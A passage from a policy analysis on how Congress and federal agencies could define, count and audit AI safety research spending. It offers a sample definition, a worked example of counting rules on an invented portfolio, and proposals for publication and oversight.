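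The widest base is best for reporting because some safety research, including much of the work on driverless vehicles, lies outside the AI component area. But it has a serious weakness as the base for a legal minimum, because more than a third of it consists of the estimated fractions described above. NSF requested $97.7 million for data management research in 2026 and counted 30 percent as AI. Lowering that estimate to 20 percent would shrink the base by almost $10 million without changing any grants. A minimum should therefore apply to named accounts, or at least to money that agencies report in full under the AI area.

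Whichever base Congress chooses, a project should count toward the safety amount only if its funding is also in the base. Otherwise an agency could raise its safety share by counting robotics projects as safety research while leaving robotics out of the base.

The published share should also appear beside the dollar amounts for safety and for AI as a whole. If safety spending had stayed at $100 million, the share would have risen from 2.4 percent in the 2025 estimate to 3.5 percent in the 2026 request only because the AI total fell.

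### A sample definition

Unlike the nanotechnology definition, one for AI should name what does not count and tell agencies where to report it:

> Safety research is research that mainly aims to learn whether AI systems can seriously harm people or escape the control of those responsible for them, or to prevent this. The harm may come from a system's errors, its behavior, or someone's misuse of its abilities. Research that uses AI against a hazard from another source does not count, and agencies must report it as "AI for safety and security." Research that mainly aims to make AI more capable or useful does not count either, and stays in its present area. Agencies must report research on the wider effects of AI that works as intended, such as effects on employment, as "societal effects." They must report safety research on general-purpose models separately from that on AI in a particular product,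 such as a car.

"AI systems" can keep the meaning that federal law already gives the term, which NITRD's agencies use. The last paragraph is there because people may mean quite different things by AI safety, such as preventing models from deceiving their users or cars from failing to detect pedestrians. Separate lines mean that readers don't have to accept each other's definitions.

The table below applies the definition to some hypothetical projects.

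| Project | Category |
|---|---|
| Examining a model's internal computations for signs of deception | Safety, general-purpose models |
| Examining them to make the model faster | AI research |
| Training a model on human preferences so that users find it more helpful | AI research |
| Testing whether such training teaches a model to hide its mistakes | Safety, general-purpose models |
| Making a driverless car stop safely when a sensor fails | Safety, particular products |
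| Extending a driverless taxi service to snowy roads | Robotics |
| Using AI to find flaws in ordinary software | AI for safety and security |
| Testing whether a model could help an attacker exploit such flaws | Safety, general-purpose models |
| Measuring how AI changes employment | Societal effects |

**Interpretability** is research into how a model's internal computations produce its answers. NITRD puts it under security and resilience, but researchers pursue it for different reasons. Some want to catch a model concealing something, while others are curious about how neural networks learn or want to build better ones. A program manager could ask whether a project would still succeed if it improved the model but revealed nothing about a risk. If so, it isn't mainly safety research. Much basic interpretability work would not count as safety research under this test, even though safety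 researchers may later depend on it, so agencies could report its funding separately as "enabling research." NIST wanted recognition for this kind of work in nanotechnology.

**Training on human preferences** is harder to classify. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more helpful. The sample definition excludes it unless preventing harm is the main aim, because otherwise much of ordinary product development could qualify. An agency that funds a separate experiment on refusals within a larger training project should count the experiment.

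**Reliability of driverless cars** belongs in the category because a car that misreads the road can kill someone. But almost any improvement in driving can pass as safety work. The sensor project in the table is meant to prevent crashes in places where the cars already drive, while the snow project is meant to let them drive in more places. If a real proposal includes both, the manager has to look at its budget. NITRD notes that the Department of Transportation has activities related to robotics but reports no funding for them, so anyone setting up a new safety line would need to ask the department for the figures directly.

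**AI that finds software flaws** resembles the nanotechnology water filter. It may prevent a great deal of harm, but the hazard comes from badly written software, and the project may reveal nothing about the risks of AI. NITRD already tells agencies to report AI that supports cybersecurity under cybersecurity, and to keep research on attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals under AI. The sample definition draws the same distinction. It would also count a study of whether criminals could use the flaw-finding model, even if the laboratory that built the model ran the study.

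**Tests of dangerous capabilities** measure, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They count as safety research because their purpose is to learn about possible harm, even when the model turns out to be harmless. A general test of biological knowledge would not count. The distinction matters for the federal figures because the supplement also describes benchmarks that agencies develop "to spur AI development," and an agency could easily put all its testing under one heading.

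**Studies of social effects** are the hardest to classify. Job losses can result from AI that works as its makers intended, so studies of them go under societal effects. A wrongful arrest may begin with a recognition error, and research on preventing such errors would count as safety research, but a study of whether the police should use facial recognition at all would go under societal effects. Nelson would presumably want both funded, and separate budget lines would let Congress see whether they were.

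### The counting rule and an invented $100 million portfolio

People who agree on the definition can still report very different shares. Suppose an agency spends $100 million on AI research in one year. The projects and amounts in this example are invented.

| Project (millions of dollars) | Cost | Only deception research counts | Primary purpose | Apportionment | Any relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
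| Detecting deception in models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Driverless-car reliability | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI for finding software flaws | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Research center that spends a fifth of its money on safety tests | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Other work | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety total | 100 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 37 |

The portfolio is worth $100 million, so the totals in the last row are also percentages. If a law required 10 percent, the agency would comply under apportionment or the any-relevance rule and violate the law under the other two, even with the same spending and the same experiments.

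The 37 percent figure is the least informative of the four because it includes $16 million that the center spent on other things and $8 million for a tool against a hazard that does not come from AI. The 3 percent figure is useful to someone who cares only about deception, but it omits research on a system that could kill people. That leaves 9 and 13 percent, and the choice between them depends entirely on the center.

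Under apportionment, the agency's compliance may depend on a manager's guess about how much of the center's budget goes to safety tests. The other projects provide 9 percent, so the agency needs only another $1 million, or 5 percent of the center's budget, to reach the 10 percent minimum. If the center spent 4 percent on safety tests, the correct total would be 9.8 percent, and the agency would miss the minimum. But if the manager rounded the 4 percent up to 10, the agency would report 11 percent and pass. NSF's AI percentages suggest that agencies do estimate in steps of ten.

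A workable rule would let an agency count part of a project only when that part has its own budget, staff or written work plan. Otherwise the agency would classify the whole project by its main aim. The center in the example could count $4 million if its safety tests had a budget line, and nothing if they didn't. This rule would leave out some real safety research, but it would encourage centers to budget for safety tests separately, which is useful in any case.

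The government funds a network of such centers, the National AI Research Institutes, which the supplement lists among its important investments. A center's award may run for several years. If the $20 million in the example were spread evenly over five years, the safety tests would cost $800,000 a year. Counting the full $4 million in the first year would make it look as if safety funding had been cut in later years.

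If the agency files the driverless-car project under robotics and the base is limited to the AI area, the portfolio would be worth $94 million and the apportioned safety amount would be $7 million, or 7.4 percent. The agency would then fail the same rule it met when the project was counted as AI.

### Who checks

The GAO audits of nanotechnology show that an outside reader can identify mislabeled projects using abstracts and interviews. One of the AI bills, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), introduced in February by Senator Young and three cosponsors, would establish AI standards and related programs. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, the bill also requires reports and audits from GAO and inspectors general, the auditors who work inside individual agencies.

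To audit a safety category, an inspector general could check one agency's project files every year, and GAO could compare agencies at longer intervals. Neither is likely to employ many people who can tell whether an interpretability proposal is mainly about risk, so they would need technical reviewers. As with the genome program, the people who know the field best may have received its grants, so the auditors should at least publish the reviewers' funding sources.

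Unlike GAO in its nanotechnology audits, an auditor of the AI research budget should also draw a random sample of projects outside the safety category. Suppose there are 5,000 such projects, and four in a sample of 200 are mainly about safety. That rate of 2 percent implies about 100 missing projects. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 250, but even this wide range would show whether the omissions are minor or large enough to change the total.

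The law should also require a response to audits. OSTP did not implement GAO's recommendations on nanotechnology reporting, and this had no consequence for the published figures. A better rule would require the agency to use the next budget supplement to correct the total or explain, project by project, why it disagrees.

### What to publish

The safety table could follow one already in NITRD's supplement, which lists each agency's spending on advanced wireless research for three years. Advanced wireless is a line within the larger communications area, and its 2026 request totals $173.6 million. The safety table would instead draw on all 12 component areas. Agencies already report a subcategory this way, so the change would take little more than new instructions to them.

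The project list would take more work. NITRD's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), an appendix to the previous year's supplement, connected agencies' priorities with their programs, but the 2026 edition has no such appendix. Restoring it with an amount for each program would be a start, but an auditor would still need grant numbers and abstracts.

AI also raises a confidentiality problem that was less pressing for studies of sunscreen. A report on how a model helped with a cyberattack might help an attacker, and companies may insist on secrecy before letting researchers test an unreleased model. S. 3952 protects some of the confidential data that companies provide. Agencies should still publish the budget figures, because they can disclose a project's title, cost and category without revealing its methods. If even the title is sensitive, the table should show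 how many projects the agency withheld and their total cost, and an auditor with the right clearance should check them.

### Where AI differs from the earlier programs

AI safety research can make a system more capable, or at least more useful, whereas testing a nanoparticle's toxicity doesn't usually make the particle more powerful. This is because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell as well as easier to control. The government's description of the field combines the two aims. NITRD lists controllability and "steerability" as parts of AI security, and it says research on human-AI collaboration will bring both higher productivity and fewer technology risks.

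Nanotechnology had a milder version of this problem, since a less toxic drug carrier is also a better product. The problem may affect a much larger share of an AI safety category. Excluding everything that could improve a model would leave out some of the most useful safety work, so the project list should record whether each project is also expected to increase capability. Congress could then see how much of the safety total goes to research that companies already have a commercial reason to fund.

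The boundaries of AI safety are also less settled than those of nanotechnology safety. The nanotechnology agencies argued about which projects studied toxicity, but hardly anyone disputed that toxicity was a risk. Writers on AI disagree about which harms to include. Nelson starts from injuries and injustices that have already happened, Coral thought that a focus on catastrophe had misdirected policy, and the latest federal description emphasizes security against adversaries.

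Safety can be hard to separate from social questions even in technical work. Making Science Public points out that developers have to translate values such as fairness into mathematical goals. A project that trains a system to be equally accurate for different groups involves both engineering and a decision about fairness. The sample definition would count it as safety research if the errors could lead to serious harm, such as a wrongful arrest, but reasonable officials would disagree about less serious cases. Separate budget lines make such disagreements visible but don't settle them. The definition will probably need revision sooner than the nanotechnology one did.

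The largest difference is that companies far outspend the federal government on AI. Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* reported that technology companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI development in 2025. The federal estimate for AI research that year was $4.2 billion, about 1.4 percent of that amount. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that a federal safety share describes only a small part of the field. That share could double while total safety research declined, if companies cut theirs.

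Companies also pay for much of the safety research on their own models, and they control outsiders' access to those models. A federal category cannot show how much companies spend unless they agree to report it or Congress requires them to. Even then, companies would be tempted, as the agencies are, to define safety research too broadly, and an auditor would have less right to see their projects than the agencies' projects.

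A small federal program could still matter, because it can pay people who do not work for the developers. The supplement describes federal AI research as complementing industry investment, and independent tests of commercial models would fit that purpose well. A law that reserves funds for these tests should also give researchers a way to obtain the models. Otherwise, the agency may meet its percentage by funding studies of older systems that companies no longer mind outsiders examining.
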